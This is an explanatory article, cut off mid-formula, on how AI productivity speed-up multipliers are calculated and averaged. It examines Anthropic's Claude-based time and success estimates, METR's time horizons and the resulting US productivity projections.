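# How AI speed-ups are measured, and why they look largest where AI is least likely to succeed

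## What a speed-up multiplier measures

A speed-up multiplier is the factor by which AI shortens the time a person needs for a task. In data on AI use from 2025 and 2026, harder tasks have larger multipliers, but AI also fails at them more often.

Researchers draw large conclusions from these multipliers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used them in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) to project growth in US labour productivity. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, studies them because faster programmers could speed up AI research. Yet published values range from a little under 1, which means that AI slowed people down, to about 100. Differences in tasks and tools explain some of that range. Much of the rest comes from what people choose to time and how they average it.

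The multiplier m is the time without AI, H, divided by the time with AI, A. H is how long a competent person would need to do the task alone. A is how long the person spends on the task when using AI, including prompting and checking. Anthropic (2026) used this definition in its January report on how people use Claude, with the example of a one-hour task that takes ten minutes with AI, which gives a multiplier of 6. H is also used to measure how big or hard a task is, and is then called task length.

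The success rate, written p, is the share of attempts in which the person ends up with an acceptable result. It must be measured separately, because a multiplier can rise while the work gets worse. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two analysts who use the same AI model to write a one-page financial brief, which takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft without checking it and sends it out after six minutes with both wrong figures still in it. The multiplier is 2.6 for the first analyst and 15 for the second.

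Studies also use different standards for acceptable work. In Anthropic's data, Claude itself judges whether a conversation succeeded. Other researchers ask human experts to compare finished work without knowing who produced it. A 70% success rate under one standard may not be equivalent to 70% under another.

### Time saved and multipliers

Many studies report time saved as a share of the original time instead of reporting a multiplier. This share is 1 − A/H, so the multiplier is 1 divided by the share of time that remains.

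| Time saved | A 60-minute task now takes | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −19% (19% longer) | 71 minutes | 0.84x |
| 0% | 60 minutes | 1x |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 2x |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 5x |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 10x |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 20x |

The multiplier rises faster as the percentage of time saved increases. Going from 50% to 60% saved raises the multiplier from 2 to 2.5, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from 5 to 10. When the multiplier is high, a small error in A therefore makes a large difference to m. If someone appears to finish a 600-minute task in 20 minutes with AI, the multiplier is 30. If they also spent ten minutes checking the result after closing the chat window, the true multiplier is 20, though time saved falls only from 96.7% to 95%.

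The sign of a reported speed-up can be confusing when the figure is a percentage change in time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, a multiplier of 1/1.19, or 0.84. The paper called negative changes in time "speedup", which a footnote acknowledged was a mild abuse of language, since speed is a rate. METR used the same convention in a follow-up and reported "a speedup of -18%" for one group of developers. This means that tasks took 18% less time, a multiplier of about 1.22, but a reader could easily take it for a slowdown.

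### Which average

The average speed-up across several tasks depends on how it is calculated, which few headlines mention. Suppose AI cuts one task from 60 minutes to 30 and another from 600 minutes to 20. The multipliers are 2 and 30, and their mean is 16. Adding up the minutes before dividing gives 660/50, or 13.2. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is about 7.7. Averaging the percentage of time saved on each task, 50% and 96.7%, gives 73.3%, which converts to a multiplier of only 3.75.

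*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026), written for engineers who compare computers, gives a rule for choosing an average. The geometric mean is right if a given percentage change matters equally on every task, long or short. If the total time matters, the average has to weight each task properly. For AI speed-ups, that means using the ratio of the totals, 13.2 in the example, which is also what a manager who pays for hours would want to know. The geometric mean of 7.7 describes a typical proportional change and gives the ten-hour task the same weight as the one-hour task.

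The plain mean of 16 is harder to defend. If AI halves the time for one task and doubles it for another, the multipliers are 2 and 0.5. Their mean is 1.25, so AI looks 25% faster. But the inverted ratios also have a mean of 1.25, which makes working without AI look 25% faster. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast software fixes run, uses this pair of ratios to argue for the geometric mean, which is 1 in both cases.

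The choice of average changes real results too. Lijo reanalyzed data from the trial by Becker and colleagues and found that the same 246 tasks show a slowdown of 19% by the geometric mean or 24% by the ratio of average times. The choice can even determine whether AI appears to help. In Lijo's simulated example, AI lengthens the typical task by 10.5% but cuts total hours by 10.4%, because the savings fall on the long tasks.

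In Anthropic's January report, tasks average 3.1 hours without AI and 15 minutes with it. Dividing the first average by the second gives a multiplier of about 12 for all the conversations together. A few very long tasks could account for much of that multiplier, and we can't tell from the two averages alone whether they do.

### Three questions

People often use a single multiplier to answer three questions:

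- How much faster are the attempts that succeed?
- How much faster are all attempts, including those that fail?
- How much faster is all of a person's work?

A multiplier for successful attempts measures how much AI speeds up work when it succeeds. The effective multiplier covers all attempts, so it includes the time people lose on failures. The two can differ greatly. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its set of professional test tasks, it said its models were roughly 100 times as fast as human experts. Lijo points out that the accompanying paper reports a speed-up of 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures.

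The multiplier for a person's whole work also depends on the hours spent without AI. In an analysis of its own staff's sessions with a coding agent, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI at a multiplier of 4 and four hours in meetings at a multiplier of 1. Without AI, the same output would have taken 16 hours of coding plus the four hours of meetings, so the researcher does 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day, an overall multiplier of 2.5.

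This calculation depends on which day is measured. The four hours of coding come from a day that already includes AI. If the researcher had instead spent four hours coding and four in meetings before AI arrived, a multiplier of 4 would cut the coding to one hour. The old eight-hour day would then take five hours, an overall multiplier of 1.6. This figure and the earlier one are both correct for the day they describe. They differ because the researcher with AI does four times as much coding, and timing the work can't establish whether the extra code is worth as much as the old code.

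### The missing time without AI

A person who has just finished a task with AI cannot go back and do it for the first time without AI, so H is almost never observed for that task. Statisticians call this inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference.

It is also unclear whose time H should measure. A specialist may be quicker than the "competent person" in the definition, and METR warns that this inflates its own staff's multipliers. Some users could not have done the task at all. In the January report, Claude estimated that users could have completed 82% of software requests on their own. For the rest, H is the time a professional would take, and the user would have had to find one.

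The baseline, which is the time a task takes without AI, may also be rising. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers who are used to AI now work more slowly without it than engineers did before such tools existed. Its hypothetical example is a task that took eight hours without AI in 2024 and takes 20 today. If the task takes two hours with AI in both cases, its multiplier would rise from 4 to 10 without any improvement in the AI.

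Researchers have four ways to fill the gap.

**A model's estimate.** Anthropic gives Claude the transcript of a conversation and asks how many hours a competent professional with the right background and tools would need for the same work. A separate prompt asks how many minutes the user spent. Both numbers in the ratio are therefore estimates. This method is practical to run on a million conversations, but the transcript leaves out any checking or repair the user does after the chat ends, which makes the multiplier too large.

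**A person's estimate.** METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work, and advised caution about the answers. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%. Two experiments with short tasks suggest that the error lies in A, the time with AI, rather than in H, the time without it, even though people never observe H. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that participants predicted their unaided times about correctly, but that working with AI took almost a minute longer than they predicted. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that the predicted time with AI on simple tasks was 43.3 seconds, while the actual time was 86.2 seconds.

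**A randomised comparison.** In a randomised trial, chance decides which tasks or people get AI. Becker and colleagues had 16 developers list real jobs from their own software projects, then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each job. The two groups of jobs should therefore be alike on average, so the jobs without AI can be used to estimate the missing H for the others. Of the four methods, this is the strongest for measuring an average effect, but it reveals little about single tasks. Lijo calculates that the trial's data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the jobs. The trial also compares jobs where AI was allowed with jobs where it was forbidden, and developers sometimes didn't use AI when they were allowed to.

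Some benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, include the time that humans need for each task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, according to experts' estimates. METR uses human timings to calculate a time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The AI usually works alone on a benchmark, so dividing the human's time by the model's running time does not give m as defined above, because it omits the minutes that a person would spend on instructions and review.

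Data on real use are also skewed because users bring a chatbot the tasks they expect it to help with. This is a selection effect, which occurs when the observed tasks or people are not a random sample of those of interest. It can raise both multipliers and success rates, because people leave out tasks that AI would barely speed up and tasks it would probably get wrong. Random assignment does not correct for selection that happens before it, so a trial still misses any jobs that developers keep off the task list.

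Anthropic sorts conversations into O\*NET tasks, the standard work activities in a US Department of Labor database of occupations, and reports its findings for each task. These tasks are broad categories. One of them, which METR (2026) quotes in a note on how AI changes people's choice of work, is reading written material and rewriting it in another language, which covers translating a single paragraph as well as a long contract. When Anthropic compares multipliers for easy and hard O\*NET tasks, each data point therefore summarises many conversations of very different sizes, and a large multiplier for translation may come mostly from the single paragraphs.

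## Estimating time saved from 100,000 chatbot conversations

Until late 2025, Anthropic's published data on Claude use counted conversations without measuring how much work each one involved. Ten code changes counted as ten, even if nine were small documentation edits and one was a critical infrastructure change. In a November 2025 study for Anthropic, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory had Claude estimate times for 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Anthropic has since reused the method almost unchanged, and METR adopted the study's definition of the multiplier for coding agents, so the study's errors may carry over to later work.

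### The two prompts

Claude estimates the time without AI (H) and the time with AI (A) in separate prompts. For H, it must estimate how long a professional who already has all the background information would take to complete "the tasks done by the Assistant". It writes two to five sentences of reasoning before giving a number of hours.

The prompt for A lists the number and complexity of the user's messages as factors to consider, along with the time needed to read the replies, think of questions and review the output at realistic speeds. Claude may also count time spent running code or carrying out suggestions outside the chat, if directly relevant, though it mostly has to guess how long that took.

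The wording of the prompt for H can make the estimate too low or too high. The prompt assumes a professional who already has all the background. A real colleague would need a briefing, so H may understate the time needed to get the work done some other way, as Anthropic acknowledges. H can also be too high because it covers everything Claude produced, whether or not the user needed it. If someone wants a short answer and gets a ten-page report, H is the time it takes to write ten pages.

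For its January 2026 report, Anthropic compared prompts with and without the written reasoning. It dropped the reasoning from most of its new measures but kept it for both time estimates, where it substantially improved the results.

Anthropic then matched each conversation to an O\*NET task and took the median estimate for each task. For its overall averages, it weighted these medians by the number of conversations. It used medians because Claude sometimes gives extreme estimates, such as years of human work for some programming tasks. Suppose five conversations for one task have estimates of 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 2,000 hours. Their mean is about 401 hours and their median is 1. The median is clearly the better summary here, but it would also hide a real 2,000-hour project.

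### Results

The tasks would take 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI saves about 80% of that time, a multiplier of 5. The median conversation has a time saving of 84%, or a multiplier of about 6. The examples that Anthropic gives for particular kinds of work vary a lot more:

| Work | Time saved | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Checking diagnostic images | 20% | 1.25x |
| Hardware issues | 56% | 2.3x |
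| Interpreting financial data | 80% | 5x |
| Writing invoices, memos and similar documents | 87% | 7.7x |
| Healthcare assistance | 90% | 10x |
| Compiling information from reports | about 95% | about 20x |
| Developing a curriculum | 96% | 25x |

The curriculum figure comes from tasks that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI and that users finished in 11 minutes, a speed-up of 24.5 times (270 minutes divided by 11). Anthropic suggests that checking images has a low multiplier because experts already do it quickly, and that compiling information has a high one because Claude reads and extracts text much faster than people can.

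Most O\*NET tasks have time savings between 50% and 95%, with a peak between 80% and 90%. Savings of 50% to 95% are equivalent to speed-ups of 2x to 20x.

Task length also differs by occupation. Management tasks average 2.0 hours without AI and legal tasks 1.8, while food preparation tasks, such as planning a menu, take half an hour or less. The tasks people bring to Claude tend to be longer in occupational groups with higher wages (a correlation of 0.8). But longer tasks don't always have larger multipliers. Healthcare support tasks average about half an hour, yet healthcare assistance is near the top of the table.

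Randomised trials have usually found smaller gains. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, as well as trials in which people lost time. It says its own estimate may be higher because the trials tested earlier models, or because its method misses work people do after the chat.

### Testing the estimates

Anthropic first checked whether the prompt's wording mattered by running different versions on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. One version asked about an "employee with appropriate skills" and another about a "skilled professional". The estimates of H correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 (1 is a perfect correlation) on a logarithmic scale, which compares times by their ratios. So the exact wording makes little difference. But this test doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a model that always doubled the true time would also pass.

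The harder test used 1,000 tickets from open-source projects in JIRA, a program software teams use to track their work. Each ticket had a developer's time estimate and the time the work actually took. Claude saw only the ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code and how long similar jobs had taken.

| Who made the estimate | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of logarithms |
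|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation measures how well the estimates order tasks by length. Claude is close to the developers on this measure, and Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are only slightly worse than theirs. The gap is wider in the second column, which measures how closely the estimates follow the actual times in proportion. Squaring those correlations shows that the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in the logarithm of actual time, and Claude's for 21%. The second column matters more for a multiplier, because a ratio depends on the sizes of the times as well as their order.

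It is hard to know how far this result applies to chat transcripts. Claude had less information with the tickets, and the prompt told it to give a number without explaining, so it may do better with a full conversation. But the test covers only software, and computing and mathematics made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations in Anthropic's January report. Tickets with developers' estimates may also be unusual. In *JOSSE*, Alhamed and Storer (2022) collected JIRA tickets from the Apache, JBoss and Spring projects, and only 19% had an expert's estimate.

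Neither test covers A, which is a serious gap because small errors in A matter so much. An 80% saving on a 1.4-hour task leaves about 17 minutes. If users spend another 17 minutes checking and repairing the result after they close the chat, the average multiplier falls from 5 to 2.5. For the curriculum, 11 more minutes would cut the multiplier from 25 to 12, and a teacher could easily spend that long reading a curriculum before using it. Anthropic calls this unseen work the study's most notable limit and thinks its estimates probably overstate current gains somewhat.

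### Errors on short and long tasks

In the ticket test, Claude overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones, so its estimates covered a narrower range than the real times, an error known as compression. It also overestimated more often than it underestimated. Anthropic infers that real tasks may vary more in length than its figures show and may be slightly shorter overall.

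Other companies' models have similar trouble estimating how long tasks take. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long an expert would need for a task, and included reference points in the prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that annotators had sorted into four bands from under 15 minutes to over four hours, the models' estimates bunched together and barely separated the longer bands. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles with recorded human solving times, both models got the order roughly right but consistently overestimated the times. A correction that works for one kind of task may therefore fail on another.

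Compression matters for any comparison of easy and hard tasks. Suppose that Claude doubles the length of a short task and halves the length of a long one, but gets the time with AI right:

| | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| True time without AI | 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| Claude's estimate of it | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Time with AI | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| True multiplier | 3x | 12x |
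| Estimated multiplier | 6x | 6x |

The long task's true multiplier is four times the short one's, but their estimated multipliers are the same. If compression were the only error, the true gap between easy and hard tasks would be larger than the gap in the data.

Unseen work can have the opposite effect. Suppose the user of the long task spent another 40 minutes checking it outside the chat. The time with AI is then an hour and the true multiplier is 4, not much above the short task's 3. People probably spend longer checking a long piece of work than a short one, but we can't tell from the transcripts how much longer. The ticket test gives some idea of the size of the error in H, but there is no comparable test for A.

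### From single tasks to the whole economy

Anthropic used the multipliers to ask what would happen to US labour productivity, the output per hour of work, if everyone used AI in this way. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the O\*NET tasks in each occupation and estimate the share of working time that each one takes. Claude makes these estimates as well. It thinks, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code.
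2. Take the natural logarithm of each task's multiplier, ln m, as its productivity gain. Tasks that don't appear in the data get a gain of zero.
3. Weight each gain by the task's share of working time and by the occupation's share of all US wages.
4. Add up the results and spread the total over ten years, the time Anthropic allows for AI to reach everyone.

The result is an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. This does not account for failed tasks, which Anthropic adjusted for later. US productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since 2019, so the extra growth would double the rate. Software developers account for 19% of the gain, and general and operations managers for about 6%. Restaurants and construction add little, mostly because few of their tasks appear in the conversations. Anthropic presents the figure as an exercise rather than a prediction, since the estimate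 assumes that AI stays at its 2025 level for ten years and that everyone adopts it.

The rule behind the third and fourth steps is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It holds that when one part of an economy becomes slightly more productive, total output rises in proportion to that part's share of the economy. As Anthropic notes, this is a first-order approximation for a competitive economy without distortions. For Anthropic's purpose it can be written as

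growth in output ≈ the sum over all tasks of s × ln m,

where s is the task's share of all wages.

METR roughly reconstructed the result from two numbers. People regularly use Claude for O\*NET tasks that make up about 11% of US wages, and the multiplier on those tasks is 5. This gives 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%, which over ten years is close to Anthropic's 1.8 points a year. In an earlier draft about the same study, *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), Tom Cunningham of METR instead multiplied 25% of tasks by an 80% saving to get 20%. Both are outsiders' simplifications of a sum over thousands of tasks.

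The logarithm in Hulten's formula assumes that people do more of a task when it gets faster. Suppose someone does a one-hour task once a day, and AI cuts it to 12 minutes. If they still do it once a day, they save 0.8 hours. Hulten's formula puts the gain at ln 5, or 1.61 hours, because it assumes that they keep spending an hour a day on the task and do it five times. Each extra repetition counts as a gain of less than an hour, since the person didn't think it worth an hour before. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) describes this as an assumption that people do 1% more of a task whenever the time it takes falls by 1%.

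For small changes the assumption hardly matters. A multiplier of 5 is a large change, and here the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Cunningham calculates what happens when AI makes 10% of a person's work five times as fast:

- If the person needs every kind of work in fixed proportions (σ = 0), output rises by 8.7%, because the other 90% holds everything up.
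- If people keep dividing their time as before (σ = 1, the case that matches Hulten's formula), it rises by 17.5%.
- If the faster work can easily replace other work (σ = 2), it rises by 40%.

In Anthropic's January report, setting σ to 0.5 reduced the estimated extra growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9, while setting it to 1.5 raised the estimate to between 2.2 and 2.6. The right value is still unknown and can't be determined from the transcripts alone.

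### Shifts within an O\*NET task

METR thinks Anthropic's estimate of the economic gain is probably too high for another reason. It accepts that a multiplier of 5 is plausible for the things people ask Claude to do, but objects to applying that multiplier to everything else in the same O\*NET task.

One of METR's examples is translation, where a single O\*NET task covers both short paragraphs and long contracts. AI may save much less time on a contract, because a translator may have to check every term. If short translations take almost no effort, people will ask for more of them, including some they would not have bothered with before. Short translations, which AI speeds up most, will then make up a larger share of the conversations.

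METR's other example is a request to write a memo from given source material. Suppose an office worker spent ten hours a week on memos before AI. Nine of those hours went on memos that depend on talking to colleagues, which AI doesn't speed up. The other hour went on summaries of documents, which AI makes five times as fast. The worker now writes five times as many summaries and still spends ten hours a week on memos. The chat transcripts contain only the summaries, so the multiplier for the whole O\*NET task appears to be 5. But the memos the worker wrote each week before AI would still take 9.2 hours with it, a multiplier of 1.09. Hulten's formula would make this worker's gain ten times too large, because it would apply ln 5 to all ten hours instead of one.

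The worker's total time on memos hasn't changed, so a survey of how people divide their hours between O\*NET tasks would not reveal the problem. Varying σ doesn't solve it either, because Anthropic's January calculation still gives every instance of a task the same multiplier, even though it lets people move between O\*NET tasks.

Anthropic's weights describe how people divided their time before AI, so they leave out the benefit of moving towards work that AI has made faster. METR would expect this alone to make the estimate too low, but it judges that shifts within O\*NET tasks probably matter more and make the estimate too high. It doesn't measure those shifts. If they are large enough, the value of people's work may increase only a tiny amount even when the multiplier on the observed conversations is very high. Measuring them would require data on the memos and translations that people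 still do without Claude, which don't appear in Claude's transcripts.

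## Anthropic's finding that harder tasks are sped up more and fail more often

Anthropic's study of 100,000 conversations did not measure whether Claude did the work properly. The company added such a measure in its January 2026 report, by Ruth Appel, Maxim Massenkoff and colleagues. The report is part of the Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, and is the main source for the finding that harder tasks are sped up more but fail more often.

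The report covers one million conversations from Claude.ai and one million records from Claude's API, which companies' own software uses to send requests to the model. Both samples are from November 13 to 20, 2025. Most of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's summary of the report. Claude estimated from the transcripts how long tasks take with and without AI, much as before.

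### How Claude rated difficulty and success

Anthropic measured difficulty by having Claude estimate how many years of schooling someone would need to understand the user's prompt. Twelve years is a high-school education and sixteen is a college degree. Anthropic checked the estimates against US data on workers' education. Occupations whose tasks had higher estimates also had more workers with a bachelor's degree, though Anthropic thinks Claude may somewhat underestimate the schooling many tasks need.

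Reading level is an imperfect stand-in for difficulty because a request that is easy to understand, such as one to build a chess game, can be hard to carry out. In its June report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude's replies take about one more year of schooling to understand than the prompts. The gap is wider when users describe something to build, at 1.7 years for apps and websites, 1.9 for games and 2.6 for images and graphics. Some difficult building work therefore counts as easy in the January data, which blurs the comparison between easy and hard tasks.

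Claude also judged from the transcript whether it had completed the task. Anthropic chose how to word this question by comparing Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback. Claude's answers matched the researcher's more closely when the question was simple than when it was detailed. Anthropic is confident that its measures point in the right direction but doesn't treat any of them as exact.

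Claude rates success from the transcript, which rarely contains enough evidence to tell whether the work was good. If a user copies some code and it crashes an hour later, Claude can't see the crash. Claude may also rate a financial brief with two wrong figures as a success if nobody in the conversation notices them. Such errors are probably harder to spot in difficult work, so as tasks get harder, the true success rate may fall faster than Claude's ratings do.

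### Multipliers and success by level of schooling

On Claude.ai, the average speed-up is 9x for prompts that need 12 years of schooling and 12x for those that need 16. The success rate falls from 70% for tasks below high-school level, such as answering basic questions about products, to 66% for college-level tasks, such as developing an analysis plan.

These results compare different kinds of work. Anthropic averaged the conversations for each O\*NET task, dropped tasks with fewer than 100 conversations, and fitted a straight line through the rest. It did not observe people doing an easy and a hard version of the same job.

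The multiplier rises by a third between the two levels, while the success rate falls by only four percentage points. To test whether failures could explain the difference in multipliers, Anthropic left out tasks with low success rates and, separately, discounted each multiplier by the chance of success. Harder tasks still had higher multipliers in both tests, though Anthropic describes the remaining trend as weaker.

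Multiplying the published average speed-ups by the success rates gives 6.3 for the easier tasks (9 × 0.70) and 7.9 for the harder ones (12 × 0.66), which reduces the advantage of the harder tasks from 33% to about 26%. The advantage would disappear if the harder tasks' success rate fell to about 53%. This simple, rough calculation doesn't count the hours someone may lose to a failed attempt.

Errors in the time with AI are a bigger threat to the result. A 3.1-hour task, the average length on Claude.ai, takes 21 minutes at the high-school-level multiplier of 9 and 15.5 minutes at the college-level multiplier of 12. That difference disappears if people spend about five more minutes outside the chat checking college-level work than checking high-school-level work. Discounting by the success rate can't correct for this, because the extra minutes are missing from the measured time even when the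 task succeeds.

Anthropic found little sign that users hand over hard tasks more completely, which would also reduce the time they spend. The share of conversations in which people delegate the whole task is about the same at every level of schooling, and Claude.ai users give Claude only slightly more freedom to make decisions when the prompt is harder.

The link between difficulty and success is less consistent when Anthropic compares places instead of tasks. Countries whose users write more advanced prompts have lower success rates, perhaps because educated users attempt harder tasks. Among US states, more advanced prompts go along with higher success, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant once Anthropic controls for income, task length and other differences. More advanced prompts may reflect harder tasks, which lower the success rate, more capable users, who raise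 it, or both.

### Chat and API use

The API records have larger multipliers than the chats and fail more often:

| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| First average divided by second | 12x | 20x |
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Work-related | 46% | 74% |
| User delegates with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |

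Difficulty alone can't explain this contrast, because API tasks are shorter on average than chat tasks and have higher multipliers at every level of schooling. Anthropic suggests that businesses choose API tasks that are easy to automate. The mix of work also differs. Computing and mathematics make up 52% of API records and 36% of chats, while teaching makes up 4% of API records and 16% of chats.

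Much of the gap may come from what counts as one attempt. A Claude.ai conversation can run to many messages, but an API record is a single prompt and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, and Anthropic can't link the records. Suppose someone needs three exchanges of five minutes each to get a one-hour job right, and Claude redoes the whole job each time. This would count as one success with a multiplier of 4 in the Claude.ai data, but as two failures and a success, each with a multiplier of 12, in the API data. The API data would therefore show three times the multiplier and a third of the success rate for the same work.

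It is also unclear whose time the five-minute API figure measures. When a company's program sends a request automatically, there may be no person waiting for that answer, and the record mostly leaves out the time people spend writing the program and checking its results.

### Success falls as tasks get longer

Besides schooling, Anthropic used task length as a measure of difficulty. In the API data, Claude succeeds on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. A line fitted to the data falls to 50% at 3.5 hours.

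That figure seems high, since the average API record is a 1.7-hour task with a success rate of 49%. Both figures can be right because Anthropic fitted the line to averages for O\*NET tasks, so a rare kind of work may count as much as a common one. If the most common requests, such as fixing software errors, fail unusually often for their length, the typical request will succeed less often than the line predicts.

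Anthropic estimates that success on Claude.ai falls to 50% for tasks of about 19 hours, a figure it got by extending a trend line beyond the data. A line from the chat averages, 67% success at 3.1 hours, to that point drops only about one percentage point per hour, so a small error in the success rate moves the 50% point by several hours. If Claude's ratings of its own success were five points too high throughout, the 50% point would fall from 19 hours to about 14.

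### METR's time horizon

Anthropic compared these 50% points with METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the task length H is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent, which is a model with tools that let it act on a computer, makes six separate attempts at each task. METR mostly scores them automatically.
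3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (H/h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When H equals h, p is one half. If b were 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of tasks four times as long. Success depends on ratios of task length here, whereas Anthropic's straight line takes off the same number of points for every extra hour.

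METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

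Sonnet 4.5's success rate falls to 50% at a task length of about 2 hours on METR's tasks, 3.5 hours in the API data and 19 hours on Claude.ai.

### Why the 50% points differ

METR gives every model the same tasks, while Claude's users choose what to ask. Anthropic notes that users consider whether Claude is likely to succeed, how long the request will take to set up and how much time it could save. Going by the GPT-5 results, if users could recognise and withhold the third of tasks on which the agent always fails, its success rate on the rest would be about 75% instead of 50%. Real users can't predict failure that well, but even a partial ability would move the 50% point to longer tasks.

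Because of this selection, a better model might not raise the success rate in Anthropic's data. Users may respond with harder versions of the same O\*NET tasks.

Chat users can also split up a long job and correct mistakes along the way. Suppose a task has four parts, and Claude has an 80% chance of getting each one right. Without help, it has a 41% chance of getting all four right (0.8⁴). If a user checks each part and asks for one new attempt when it is wrong, the chance rises to 96% for each part and 85% for the whole task. This assumes that the user catches every mistake and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Checking also takes more of the user's time, which lowers the multiplier.

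METR and Anthropic define task length differently, but adjusting for this should widen the gap slightly, not explain it. METR's professionals are new to the project, and METR thinks its times are probably too long for someone who knows it. Claude's estimates assume a professional who already has all the background. A job that METR counts as two hours should therefore be shorter by Anthropic's definition.

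The standards for success also differ, since work that looks fine in a transcript can fail METR's automatic tests. Anthropic's data also include writing, teaching and personal advice as well as software, and time horizons vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

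### METR's figures since then

Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model. By METR's estimate, Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just after Anthropic collected its data, had a horizon of about 5 hours. As models improved, METR ran short of tasks that were hard enough. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In May it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on this set.

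*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, used new and harder tasks. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But METR's usual method ignores people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the times of successful attempts suggest.

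On real work the 50% point is still much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for coding agents working alone on the company's own research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

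Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and greatly overstate how long a job AI can manage at work. METR agrees with part of this. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. However, OpenAI's figures are also improving quickly, with the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubling in seven months.

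The time horizon measures how often an agent succeeds without help, so it is only a partial guide to speed-ups. Someone who checks a model's work in stages can save a lot of time even if the model has a short horizon, and a model with a long horizon can save little if each result takes an hour to review.

### Adjusting the growth estimate for failures

Anthropic used the success rates to revise its estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. It first repeated the original calculation on the larger sample and again got 1.8 points for both the chats and the API records. API use is concentrated in fewer tasks, which lowers the estimate, but its larger multipliers offset this.

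The agreement with the earlier study is weaker evidence than it seems. Many tasks in the million conversations are rare, and Anthropic counted only those with at least 200 conversations. It says in a footnote that it chose this cutoff because it reproduces the earlier result. Lowering the cutoff to 15 conversations would give an estimate of about 5 points a year, so the choice of cutoff changes the estimate more than any adjustment for failures does.

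To account for failures, Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by its success rate before adding up:

growth in output ≈ the sum over all tasks of s × p × ln m,

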